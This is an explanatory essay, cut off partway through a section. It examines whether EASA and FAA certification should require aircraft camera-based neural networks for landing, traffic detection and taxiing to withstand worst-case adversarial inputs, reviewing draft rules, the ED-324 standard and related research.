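# Whether certification should require aircraft vision systems to withstand worst-case adversarial inputs

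## Adversarial examples and how aircraft systems are certified

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. In images, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) lists this sensitivity among the inherent weaknesses of neural networks, which are models that learn their behaviour from example data, and cites foundational work on it by Szegedy and colleagues. The weakness matters to aviation because several companies are developing systems that use neural networks to interpret images from aircraft cameras.

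Civil aircraft need certification before they enter service, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union and from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. European rules for machine learning are not yet final. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving toward requirements for individual domains.

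### The functions at issue

Landing guidance is unusually well documented in public. The Swiss company Daedalean studied its Visual Landing System with the FAA between September 2020 and September 2021, with test flights in Florida and Switzerland. Daedalean and the FAA's *VLS Project Report* describes a system whose only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. One neural network finds the runway in the full image, and a second extracts the runway's geometry from a crop. Conventional software then computes the aircraft's position relative to the runway, filters the result over successive frames and gives the deviation from the glide slope, much as a radio-based instrument landing system does. The system is attractive because it doesn't depend on ground equipment or satellites, so the camera still works when someone jams or spoofs GPS.

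The severity of a wrong output depends on who acts on it. If the system loses the runway, the pilot lands by eye, and Daedalean and the FAA class that as Minor. If it displays plausible but wrong guidance without a warning, they class the event as Major, because they expect the pilot to notice the error by looking out of the window and correct the approach. On an autonomous aircraft, the same guidance can lead to flight into terrain, which is Catastrophic. (The capitalised words are formal severity classes, defined below.) EASA discusses the same product in its Concept Paper on machine learning, Issue 02, and rates failures of the advisory version as more severe, up to Hazardous, and higher still if the system feeds an autopilot, so the severity is open to some argument even for a system this well documented.

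Traffic detection means finding other aircraft in the camera image. Targets can be tiny. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* includes a picture in which a helicopter occupies one pixel out of twelve million. Failing to alert to an aircraft on a collision course is Hazardous even when the system only advises the pilot, because nobody else may notice in time. On an autonomous aircraft, it is Catastrophic. A misleading detection is also Catastrophic on an autonomous aircraft, since it could trigger a pitch-down command close to the ground. These errors can occur without an attacker. The same study mentions a detector that consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters.

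Camera-based taxiing is less mature. Boeing's experimental system, a use case in EASA's Concept Paper, locates the taxiway centreline and obstacles, then controls thrust, nosewheel steering and brakes to follow a route the crew has approved. Lidar detects the obstacles, and Boeing intends to add cameras to classify them. The aircraft could leave the pavement if the system misplaces the centreline, or collide with a vehicle that the system misidentifies. The crew monitors the system and can override it at any time. EASA gives no severity class for this use case.

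The severity of a vision error depends largely on whether anything detects it. Daedalean and the FAA rate wrong landing guidance as Minor even on an autonomous aircraft, provided that the system or a higher-level one detects it. This is why much current research focuses on monitors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), for instance, adapts an integrity check from satellite navigation to reject faulty runway measurements in flight. An adversarial example becomes a serious safety problem when it misleads the model and neither the monitor nor the crew detects the error.

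### Worst-case robustness and average performance

A claim that a model resists adversarial examples is meaningful only if it specifies a perturbation set, which is the set of input changes the model is required or claimed to withstand. The set might contain every change that alters no pixel by more than two grey levels, or every pattern that fits in a one-metre square beside the runway. It is hard to determine how well such sets represent the inputs a camera receives in operation.

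A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker who has a copy of the network and can paint on a taxiway poses a different problem from one who can only shine a light at the aircraft. A threat model can justify a perturbation set, though an authority could also choose the set without considering an attacker. The attacks at issue are evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a model in operation, not its training data.

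With those terms the property itself is short. Let x be a camera image, f(x) the model's output, y the correct output, τ the largest acceptable error and Δ the perturbation set. The model has worst-case adversarial robustness at x if

**for every δ in Δ: |f(x + δ) − y| ≤ τ**

The bars denote an error measure suited to the function, such as the distance in metres between the computed and true positions. The formula assumes that δ leaves the correct answer unchanged, as paint or sensor noise would. The property fails if there is even one exception within Δ, however unlikely.

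The formula expresses local robustness because it concerns one image. A guarantee for all operation would have to cover every image in the operational design domain (ODD), the defined range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example for runway detection in which the runway has distinctive markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, and the whole runway is visible. Nobody can list every image that meets such conditions, and an altered image may meet all of them.

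A claim about average performance, by contrast, concerns how often the error exceeds τ on images that occur in normal operation. The evidence for it is a large, representative dataset. Daedalean and the FAA checked theirs by dividing the range of the aircraft's position parameters into 1,000 cells. About 700 contained data, and the empty ones were mostly situations too dangerous to fly. The same check is impossible for pixels. The landing network in EASA's use case takes a 512 by 512 pixel colour image, or 786,432 numbers, and splitting the range of each number in half would create so many cells that their count would have more than 236,000 digits.

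A worked example with a linear detector shows the size of the gap between the two claims. The detector multiplies each of one million pixel values by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the results, and reports a runway if the total exceeds a threshold. Half the weights are positive, where runway markings should be bright, and half are negative. Suppose every pixel shifts by one unit, up or down.

- If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel. The change in the score has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √1,000,000, which is 1,000.
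- If someone who knows the weights picks each direction so as to lower the score, nothing cancels. The score falls by 1,000,000.

For n pixels with weights of size w, each shifted by ε, an adversarial change moves the score by nwε, while a typical random change of the same size per pixel moves it by √n·wε. The adversarial effect is therefore √n times as large, which is 1,000 times for an image of a million pixels, and the ratio grows with the camera's resolution.

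Suppose an image scores 20,000 above the threshold. Random shifts would have to move the score by 20 standard deviations to hide the runway, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of that is below 10⁻⁸⁶ per image. A billion flight hours at 30 images a second would produce only about 10¹⁴ images, so testing with random noise would never reveal a problem. But an attacker could hide the runway by shifting each pixel by slightly more than a fiftieth of a unit.

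The example is exaggerated in some respects. Equal weights across all pixels give the largest ratio, and a detector that relies equally on just 100 pixels has a ratio of ten. Real networks are also not linear, and natural disturbances are seldom independent from pixel to pixel. In this detector, the effects of a uniform brightening of the scene cancel out exactly, but a shadow across the runway markings darkens mainly pixels with positive weights, so it acts somewhat like a change chosen by an attacker. Weather and light can therefore do more harm than random noise, though less than a capable attacker could.

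Partly for this reason, aviation engineers often discuss adversarial robustness without reference to an attacker. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the ability to give the same outputs under some variation of the inputs, and lists noise, corner cases and sensor malfunction as examples of abnormal inputs. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) treats robustness as one of seven main challenges for certification but excludes cybersecurity from its scope. In the legal literature, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes between adversarial and non-adversarial causes, either of which can affect the model, its inputs or its training data. The formula above applies regardless of cause, so people can support the same requirement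 for quite different reasons.

### How certification deals with failures

Vidot and colleagues summarise the basic European rules for aircraft systems as requiring, roughly, that a system should safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. To show this, the applicant (the company seeking certification) lists the ways the system can fail and classifies each by its effect. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular for large aeroplanes, pairs each class with a probability target. The last column of the table below adds the assurance level that usually goes with the class.

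| Severity class | Effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most on the order of | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more crew workload | 10⁻³ (no calculation needed) | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, crew may be unable to cope, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
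| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing an overall accident limit among possible failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective for all systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours, and a typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total. A separate rule, which doesn't depend on probability, is that no single failure may cause a catastrophic one. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single component will fail, however unlikely that is. Aviation therefore already uses worst-case reasoning, although here it applies to broken parts.

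Probability targets suit parts that wear out. A software mistake is in the code from the start and appears only when an input triggers it, so it does not occur at a rate per hour. For mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, certification relies instead on rigorous development, and the assurance level sets how much rigour is required. Daedalean and the FAA assign the landing guidance function level C when it advises a pilot and level A when it flies the aircraft. Trained models fit this scheme badly because, as Vidot and colleagues point out, the software standard requires engineers to trace every line of code to a requirement, which nobody can do for a network's learned weights. EASA's response is learning assurance, a set of planned activities that give confidence in a model built by training.

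Adversarial examples are even harder to fit into this scheme. No part has broken, and the computer runs the trained model as installed. The cause lies outside the aircraft, but the FAA's definition of an "external event", which includes icing, lightning and runway conditions, "does not cover sabotage or other similar intentional acts". A shadow that misleads a runway detector therefore belongs in the safety assessment, while a painted shape that produces the same pixels falls outside the definition if somebody put it there to cause harm. A separate security assessment, with its own industry standards (DO-326 and DO-356), covers deliberate acts. It starts from attackers and their opportunities because nobody can assign a failure rate to a person's intentions.

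Information-security and robustness assessments can both miss an attack on the camera image. In EASA's landing use case, the information-security entry covers training data storage, cryptographic checksums and the integrity of training on cloud computers. The robustness entry covers saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the output, and how model errors carry through to the position estimate. Neither mentions a pattern deliberately placed in front of the lens. EASA does not present its use cases as complete, so the omission is weak evidence of the agency's intentions, but it shows how easily responsibility for this kind of attack can be left unassigned.

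### What a requirement could be

In aviation law, a rule states what an applicant must achieve, and a means of compliance is a method the authority accepts for showing that the applicant has achieved it. A means of compliance is usually optional. EASA's *AMC 20-189* (2022), which covers the handling of known problems in software and hardware, is typical. An applicant may use another method if it meets the relevant requirements, ensures an equivalent level of safety and has EASA's approval. Worst-case robustness could therefore become a new rule, or one accepted way to satisfy the existing rule about foreseeable conditions. Under the existing rule, the FAA expects applicants to consider the external conditions that an aeroplane can reasonably expect to encounter, at severities established by certification standards and precedent. Standards or precedent would need to cover an image pattern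 in the same way.

Quite apart from its legal form, "requirement" can mean three burdens of very different weight.

In a *proof over a defined set*, the applicant shows that the formula holds without exception for a stated Δ and stated images. For the linear detector, this takes one line of arithmetic, because a margin of 20,000 over a million pixels tolerates any change smaller than 0.02 units per pixel. A deep network needs formal verification, which is a mathematical proof, usually produced by a solver, that the property holds over the whole set. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on datasets for vision-based landing, reports that researchers have already applied such techniques to networks that locate key points on a runway.

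A duty to test with adversarial inputs would require the applicant to search for damaging changes and deal with any it finds. Finding one proves that the model can fail, but a search that finds none doesn't rule out that a stronger search would. On the linear detector with its margin of 20,000, a search that uses the weights succeeds on the first attempt, while one that tries random shifts of one unit could run for the life of the fleet without succeeding. A testing duty would therefore mean little unless it also specified how strong the search must be.

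Under a duty to assess the risk, the applicant identifies who might attack, with what access and to what effect, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The applicant may add a second sensor, a better monitor or a crew procedure and leave the network unchanged. A model could violate the formula on every image and still pass if something else reliably catches its errors. For autonomous landing, Daedalean and the FAA already call for this kind of safeguard, an independent function that checks the guidance against data from other sensors so that wrong guidance does not go undetected.

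## What EASA, the FAA and the draft standards ask for

No general rule in force in the European Union or the United States requires an aircraft vision system to withstand worst-case adversarial inputs. EASA comes closest, suggesting in 2024 guidance that applicants test trained models with "adversarial" cases, but it doesn't specify how thoroughly to search for them. The FAA decides project by project what evidence it needs. An industry standard that both authorities may recognise is still a draft, and its first issue leaves out information security.

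### EASA's objectives for trained models

The most detailed text is Issue 02 of the Concept Paper that contains the landing and taxiing use cases, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024. Level 1 means AI that assists people, and Level 2 means AI that works alongside them under their oversight. The paper consists largely of numbered objectives, most of them with an "anticipated" means of compliance, which is EASA's early view of how an applicant could meet the objective. None of this is binding in itself. It matters in practice because EASA already builds project-specific conditions on it for companies that apply before the rules are ready, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. (The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.)

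EASA's definition of learning assurance requires "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities", so how strict it is depends largely on what counts as sufficient.

Generalisation is performance on data the model has not seen. Under objective LM-04, the applicant provides a bound on it of the form P(G < g) > 1 − p. Here G is the gap between the model's average error in development and its average error in operation, g is the largest acceptable gap, and p is an upper limit on the chance that an unlucky set of training data produces a gap of g or more. Because both errors are averages, even a perfect bound would not rule out individual images on which the model fails badly, any one of which could be enough for an attacker.

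The bounds are also weak. EASA prints a classical one, in which N is the number of training examples and d measures the complexity of the model family:

**G < √[(d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/p)) / N]**

If d is one million, a value chosen only for illustration, and there are 100 million training images, the bound on the gap is about 23 percentage points of error rate. Reducing the bound to one point would take roughly 125 billion images. EASA acknowledges the difficulty and suggests that applicants may instead compute bounds from a large test set.

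EASA has four robustness objectives that together cover the trained model and the inference model, which is the converted version that runs on the aircraft's computer.

| Objective | What the applicant verifies | Input changes EASA names | "Adversarial" cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model over the whole ODD | Expected fluctuations, such as sensor noise | Not listed |
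| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions | Edge and corner cases such as snow and fog; data unlike the training data | Listed as an anticipated means of compliance |
| IMP-09 | Stability of the inference model over the whole ODD | Expected fluctuations, such as sensor noise | Not listed |
| IMP-10 | Robustness of the inference model in adverse conditions | Edge and corner cases such as snow and fog; data unlike the training data | Not listed |

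Under LM-02, the applicant sets its own metrics for stability and robustness, and the acceptable level for each, before training begins. EASA adds one constraint, for stability only: "the level of the perturbation should be representative of the ODD". This is the closest these objectives come to defining a perturbation set, and the phrase can be read in two ways.

Suppose camera noise shifts each pixel by up to one unit. If "level" refers only to size, the set includes every pattern of one-unit shifts, even the one that lowers the linear detector's score by 1,000,000, and LM-12 becomes a worst-case requirement over the entire ODD. If "representative" means that the patterns should also look like those in service, the shifts are random, the score typically moves by 1,000, and the detector passes easily. The second reading is more natural, because EASA writes of anticipated perturbations, gives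 sensor noise as its example, and expects the applicant to work through verification cases, which could never cover every possible pattern.

In LM-13, EASA puts the word "adversarial" in quotation marks and uses it for test cases that are "not based on the requirements" but may still affect how the model behaves. A painted pattern fits this description, and so does an odd reflection from a wet taxiway that no requirement covers. The category is broader than attacks, so an applicant could supply such test cases without considering an attacker.

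EASA does describe one method that resembles an attack, in which a solver searches for an input that makes the model fail, and the applicant adds what it finds to the dataset and retrains the model. EASA considers formal methods promising for this objective but notes that, given the research at the time, they appeared to be limited to local evaluations. A solver could therefore prove or disprove the robustness formula around one image, but the applicant would have to show robustness across the rest of the ODD by other means. EASA expected to refine the guidance with results from MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning.

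EASA specifies no perturbation set or minimum strength for the LM-13 search, and the only pass mark is the one the applicant chose under LM-02. Retraining changes the weights, so the earlier search results no longer describe the model, and EASA does not specify when the applicant may stop. A company could therefore claim to have followed the suggestion after running only a few weak searches.

The completeness check in LM-16 would not reveal the difference. It covers the whole ODD for stability, all pairs of ODD parameters for performance, and every requirement for the machine-learning part. By EASA's definition, "adversarial" cases don't come from the requirements, so a check of requirements coverage cannot show that they are missing.

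Their absence from IMP-10 matters because conversion can alter a model, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits. Objective IMP-06 offers some protection because it requires the applicant to verify that conversion has not harmed the model's defined properties. EASA expects this to need specific techniques such as formal methods, but elsewhere it also mentions running the same test data through the original and converted models and comparing the results. The two models can give the same results on every test image and still differ on an image optimised to cause an error. The applicant is certain to examine resistance to such images only if it has listed that resistance among the properties to preserve.

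If a supplier delivers a ready-made inference model, EASA exempts the buyer from LM-13 but still requires IMP-10, so even the suggestion of "adversarial" cases no longer applies. This looks more like a side effect of the drafting than a decision about attacks, which EASA also addresses through separate information-security objectives (IS-01 to IS-03).

### The exclusion of assurance levels A and B

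EASA also limits the damage by at first accepting only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no items at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this restriction to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. An applicant also cannot lower the level on the grounds that the neural network is a small component of a larger system.

Under this exclusion, landing guidance that advises a pilot is eligible if it stays at level C, the level Daedalean and the FAA proposed, but guidance that flies the aircraft needs level A and is ineligible. A traffic detector whose missed alert is Hazardous would usually need level B, so it would be ineligible even if it only advised the pilot. EASA rated failures of the advisory landing product as up to Hazardous, and taken at face value that rating would exclude it too. Whether the product can be certified therefore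 depends on how the disagreement about severity is resolved.

While it lasts, the exclusion partly substitutes for a robustness requirement, because it keeps neural networks out of the functions where an undetected adversarial example would be deadliest. It does so without any evidence about adversarial examples. Level C still permits failures that significantly reduce safety margins and may injure people. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect EASA to revisit the limit as assurance techniques improve. If EASA relaxes it, the functions newly opened to neural networks would need another safeguard against adversarial examples.

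### From guidance to European rules

The push for binding rules comes from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). These requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that the European Commission must take them into account when it adopts rules on AI systems that serve as safety components. The amendment covers airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft.

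The phrase "take into account" leaves room for adaptation, so an aircraft manufacturer will be subject to whatever version of Article 15 the aviation rules eventually contain. EASA has considerable influence over that version. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the AI Act and the Basic Regulation, so the link between them may also change.

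Outside aviation, draft standards for the Act treat adversarial examples as a security matter, though EASA is not obliged to follow that classification. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for one draft European standard, *prEN 18282*, lists adversarial examples and data poisoning as attacks that the provider of a high-risk system should prevent, detect and respond to "where appropriate".

EASA's own rulemaking task is RMT.0742. According to its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the work builds on Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, so a future rule will probably start from the wording of LM-13. EASA first drafts a generic framework with means of compliance, then adapts the regulations for each domain. It intends to amend regulations including those on initial airworthiness and information security, so the task could change how either discipline treats attacks.

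EASA published the generic framework, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its detailed specifications are a type of soft law. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period, and EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, later gave the end date as March 2026.

EASA summarises the notice in terms of trustworthiness, innovation and maintaining the current level of safety. It gave more detail for *Navigating the Runway*, an article in Halldale's training press, mentioning verification of performance and robustness, unintended behaviour, and behaviour on data from outside the intended domain. It also confirmed that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be and bars safety-related systems from learning in service. None of these descriptions mentions attacks on a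 model's inputs, but they are short and might omit the subject even if the specifications covered it.

EASA (2026) leaned toward the same position in September, in a later paper explaining its approach to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The paper places "robustness testing" under AI assurance, and its suggested questions for applicants concern normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. It lists cyber threats separately, under operational monitoring, as something to detect and manage once the system is in service. An authority that followed this division would ask about snow and fog before approval and about attackers mainly afterwards.

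A second notice is meant to apply the framework to the individual domains. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, but did not include it in the list of recent work it gave the authorities in September. This second step matters most for aircraft certification because it would attach the generic specifications to the airworthiness rules that an applicant must meet.

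EASA (2026) proposes to extend its guidance to harder cases in Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which was released on 3 June and open for comment until 12 August. It adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also explores Level 3 (advanced automation), where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA's download page still listed the document as "proposed" in early December.

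EASA's announcement doesn't mention robustness or attacks, but both matter more at Level 3 because there may be no pilot on board to notice wrong guidance.

### The draft industry standard

Aviation authorities usually leave detailed methods to industry committees and then recognise the result. For conventional software, EASA and the FAA both accept DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International has been developing a counterpart for machine learning, which EUROCAE numbers ED-324 and SAE numbers ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that EASA already refers to the draft in its notice of proposed amendment. ED-324 could therefore become the normal way to comply in Europe.

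The committee presented Draft 7 to the FAA in August 2025. According to the slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), the standard's first issue covers models that learn offline from labelled examples and don't adapt in service, up to assurance level C. The applicant still carries out the usual hazard assessment and cannot use the standard if the result is above level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on levels A and B. The standard's limits therefore match EASA's exclusion.

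Information security is out of scope. The slides don't mention adversarial inputs or worst-case error. They describe the approach as performance-based, on the grounds that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A threshold could apply to the worst error within a perturbation set, but error acceptance normally means tolerating a known rate of mistakes, which is an average-case criterion.

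The committee approved a security subgroup in July 2025, with a gap analysis among its first tasks. The subgroup's output will be a separate document. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a report on information-security concerns in the development of AI-based systems, also in draft. Such a report can identify a problem, but an applicant can comply with ED-324 without it. The next revision of ED-203, EUROCAE's established standard on airworthiness security methods, is not due until 2029.

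The timetable for ED-324 has slipped more than once. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026 and working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. The annual report gave the third quarter of 2026, and EUROCAE's page now shows 31 December 2026, the same date as for the security report. A second issue of the standard is to add learning techniques such as reinforcement learning.

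According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worried mainly that the draft would arrive too late for the rulemaking that the AI Act requires. The FAA objected to the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model, and wanted more evaluation of the finished model. The FAA's objection matters for adversarial examples because a careful process can still produce a network that makes a damaging error on an image close to an ordinary one, and only examining the network itself would reveal this.

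### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has started from applications, whereas EASA started from guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the seven principles in the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, which include working within existing certification processes, beginning with less critical functions, distinguishing models fixed before deployment from those that keep learning, and relying on industry standards. In their summary, none of the seven concerns attacks. The roadmap sets no detailed rules, so an applicant with a novel design uses an issue paper to agree with the FAA on what evidence to provide. The paper records how the design will satisfy existing regulations.

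One neural network has gone through this process. Collins Aerospace built a function that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots, using a compact network to replace an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. It submitted a description of the network, its ODD, and its training data and process, along with test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA approved the resulting issue paper, which applies to several of its equipment standards.

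The account of this project, co-written by a Collins engineer, mentions no adversarial testing. That is unsurprising, because an altitude adviser doesn't interpret camera images, so nobody can mislead it with paint on a taxiway, and a pilot reviews each recommendation. The case shows that the FAA will approve a neural network under existing rules, but it is a poor guide to what the agency would want for a runway detector.

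The characteristics that the FAA has described in meetings with industry are a better indication. The FAA expects applicants to use them to set requirements for each system and to show that the deployed system complies. One of them is sensitivity, which the FAA defines as the change in a model's output "with respect to an input perturbation". The linear detector's response to random shifts and its thousandfold larger response to chosen ones both fit this definition, and the published wording doesn't specify which the FAA means. If the FAA meant the largest possible change, sensitivity would be a worst-case measure, and it would apply to the model on the aircraft, which EASA's IMP-10 doesn't cover.

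*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest treatment of attacks in FAA-sponsored work, and it excludes them. The report studies a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Most of the team works for GE companies, and the report is not FAA policy. The team assumed design assurance level A, which EASA won't yet accept, to put their method under strain. The method, called the Overarching Properties, is a candidate for an alternative means of compliance. It has the applicant argue that the specified behaviour is what the users want, that the implementation matches it under foreseeable conditions, and that nothing else in the product has an unacceptable effect.

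Their lowest-level requirement is that the training data exercise "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that can affect the output under foreseeable conditions. They define a robustness failure as an error caused by common environmental noise or disturbances missing from the training data, such as a slight tilt or stretching of the image. They say the argument must rule out malicious samples in the development data, but they don't mention malicious inputs in operation.

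Even for ordinary variation such as darkness, a requirement on training data guarantees little about how a model behaves. The network in the study was trained on 179,327 simulated images, about a quarter of them set at night. Its loss on test images, a measure of squared error, was still four to six times as high at night as in the other conditions.

The system's architecture adds further protection. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, feed three separate perception units, and the flight management system must announce a failure when all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Paul and colleagues rely on such downstream checks because they accept that a network will sometimes give a wrong answer to a normal-looking image. The check works well against a fault in one camera. But a false centreline painted on the runway would be in view of all three cameras, and if it shifted the three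 units' estimates by similar amounts, the flight management system would not announce a failure.

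## The case for a worst-case safety requirement

Some of the people who would have to meet a worst-case requirement expect one. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, studied a prototype Airbus network that classifies objects seen from a taxiing aircraft. Five of the nine researchers work at Airbus. They write that engineers have many ways to find adversarial inputs but no clear way to certify that none exist, and that such certification "will be required" before neural networks can enter safety-critical systems. In their conclusion, they write only that authorities "might require" confirmed robustness. Vidot and colleagues, from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, place adversarial robustness "at the heart of the certification process". Delseny and colleagues treat it as a certification challenge while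 leaving cybersecurity aside. All three groups point to noise, unusual conditions and faulty sensors, so their case has to hold even if nobody attacks an aircraft.

The case for a worst-case requirement has four premises. First, a certification authority needs confidence that equipment will not behave in harmful, unintended ways, and good average accuracy doesn't provide that confidence. Second, conventional airborne software already has to tolerate abnormal inputs. Third, aircraft of one type carry the same model, so they share its weaknesses. Fourth, adversarial search exposes unintended behaviour that ordinary test sets miss. The case depends most on the fourth premise, because it makes small, deliberately chosen pixel changes relevant to flights that nobody is attacking.

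### Average accuracy and unintended behaviour

Developers can find behaviour that nobody asked for by tracing code to requirements, but they lose this check when they train a model instead. Vidot and colleagues write that training, for example on mislabelled data, can introduce unexpected behaviour that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent, so nobody can guarantee that such behaviour is absent in operation.

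*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that mistook traffic cones for helicopters. It traces the error to training images of the R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a part shaped much like a cone. The detector had no requirement to report cones, and its code does not mention them.

An accuracy figure would not reveal such a problem. Delseny and colleagues call average performance over a dataset "definitely not a sufficient criterion" for deciding whether a system is safe. The *MLEAP Final Report*, written for EASA in 2024, raises the same concern about a 95% accuracy target, which does not specify how the 5% of errors are distributed. A runway detector that fails on every evening approach to a single runway is much more dangerous than one that fails on scattered images far from the airport, but both can have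 the same accuracy.

This premise is sound, but it supports less than it seems to. The robustness formula concerns how the output changes when an image changes slightly, so a network could satisfy it around every test image and still consistently report every cone as a helicopter. Cima and colleagues suggest other tools for these errors, such as generating images that maximise the network's response, which might reveal that it recognises helicopters by a brand logo. Vidot and colleagues themselves say that adversarial robustness only partly addresses the need to demonstrate the intended function.

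### The precedent in conventional software

DO-178C, as Delseny and colleagues summarise it, defines robustness as the extent to which software still works properly when its inputs or surroundings are abnormal. They write that developers specify how the software should behave in such cases, review the design and code to confirm that they include the protective mechanisms, and run tests with invalid values, failed inputs and overflowing timers.

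Suppose a conventional program rejects any altitude above 50,000 feet. A test at 60,000 feet runs the same instructions as one at 70,000, so engineers treat all values above the limit as one "equivalence class" and test a few of them. Together with a review of the code, these tests support a claim about every value in the class. In that sense, conventional software already meets a worst-case standard with little testing.

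Neural networks don't divide up this way. Delseny and colleagues note that most inputs to a network execute the same code, so checking which instructions ran is weak evidence that the behaviour is correct. They consider equivalence classes extremely difficult to define when the input is a set of pixels. A proof of local robustness could fill this gap. If a solver proves that the output stays acceptable for every change in Δ around an image, that neighbourhood is an equivalence class, and one test image can stand for all the others in it. Delseny and colleagues mention this use of formal proof. In this sense, worst-case robustness would restore the equivalence classes that certification already relies on.

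The DO-178C precedent, however, supports robustness only to changes that someone has defined and has a reason to expect, not to every small change that is mathematically possible. Robustness under DO-178C is relative to requirements. Somebody decided that altitudes above 50,000 feet are invalid and specified what the software should do with them. An adversarial image contains only valid pixel values, so an input check has nothing to reject. Delseny and colleagues say that the existing approach still works as long as engineers can define the perturbations, and that unknown perturbations are the difficulty.

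Delseny and colleagues also propose a weaker requirement than the formula. They want the demonstration to stay "commensurate to the encountered risks", and for more critical functions they propose quantifying or bounding how much poor robustness affects the whole system's reliability. An applicant could do that even if known adversarial examples still fooled the network, as long as other parts of the system contained the damage.

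### One model across a fleet

Aircraft that run the same approved software have the same weights, so an image that misleads one will mislead the others. This shared vulnerability matters because it affects the probability targets.

A limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, the target for a Major failure, allows about 30 cases of wrong guidance a year in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. If the causes are independent, the cases are scattered over many airports and seasons. But a shadow that falls across one runway's markings on winter afternoons could cause all 30 at one airport within a week, affecting one crew after another, without changing the annual average. A worst-case requirement would rule out such a cluster, provided that Δ includes the shadow.

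A programming mistake in conventional software also affects every aircraft that runs it. Authorities accept this because they trust the development process to remove most mistakes. The fact that a fleet shares one vision model therefore adds little on its own to the case for a worst-case requirement, but it makes any weakness that learning assurance leaves in the model more harmful.

One possible remedy is to use dissimilar models, so that they don't fail together. Recent results suggest that adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, could make this remedy less effective. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 image classifiers of different designs and found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained models fooled other models more often than those computed on ordinary models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized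 Defenses* (2026) reports a related pattern in systems that answer questions about images. Attacks computed on one image encoder trained for robustness worked more often on other robust encoders than attacks computed on an ordinary encoder, which almost never worked on them.

If a rule led every supplier to use adversarial training, separately built models might share more of their remaining weaknesses. Both studies used deliberate attacks on general-purpose models, so this concern still needs to be tested on aircraft systems. Without an attacker, a shared weakness matters only if ordinary flying produces an image that triggers it.

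### Whether the errors matter without an attacker

Adversarial search finds errors that ordinary tests miss, as the linear detector showed. Scores on other tests also don't reliably predict what a search will find. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared many models' scores on other vision benchmarks with their accuracy under attack. The correlations varied widely, and for tests of human-like behaviour they were often negative under stronger attacks.

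The case for a safety rule also depends on these errors, or related ones, occurring in ordinary flight. The evidence on this is mixed, and much of it is old.

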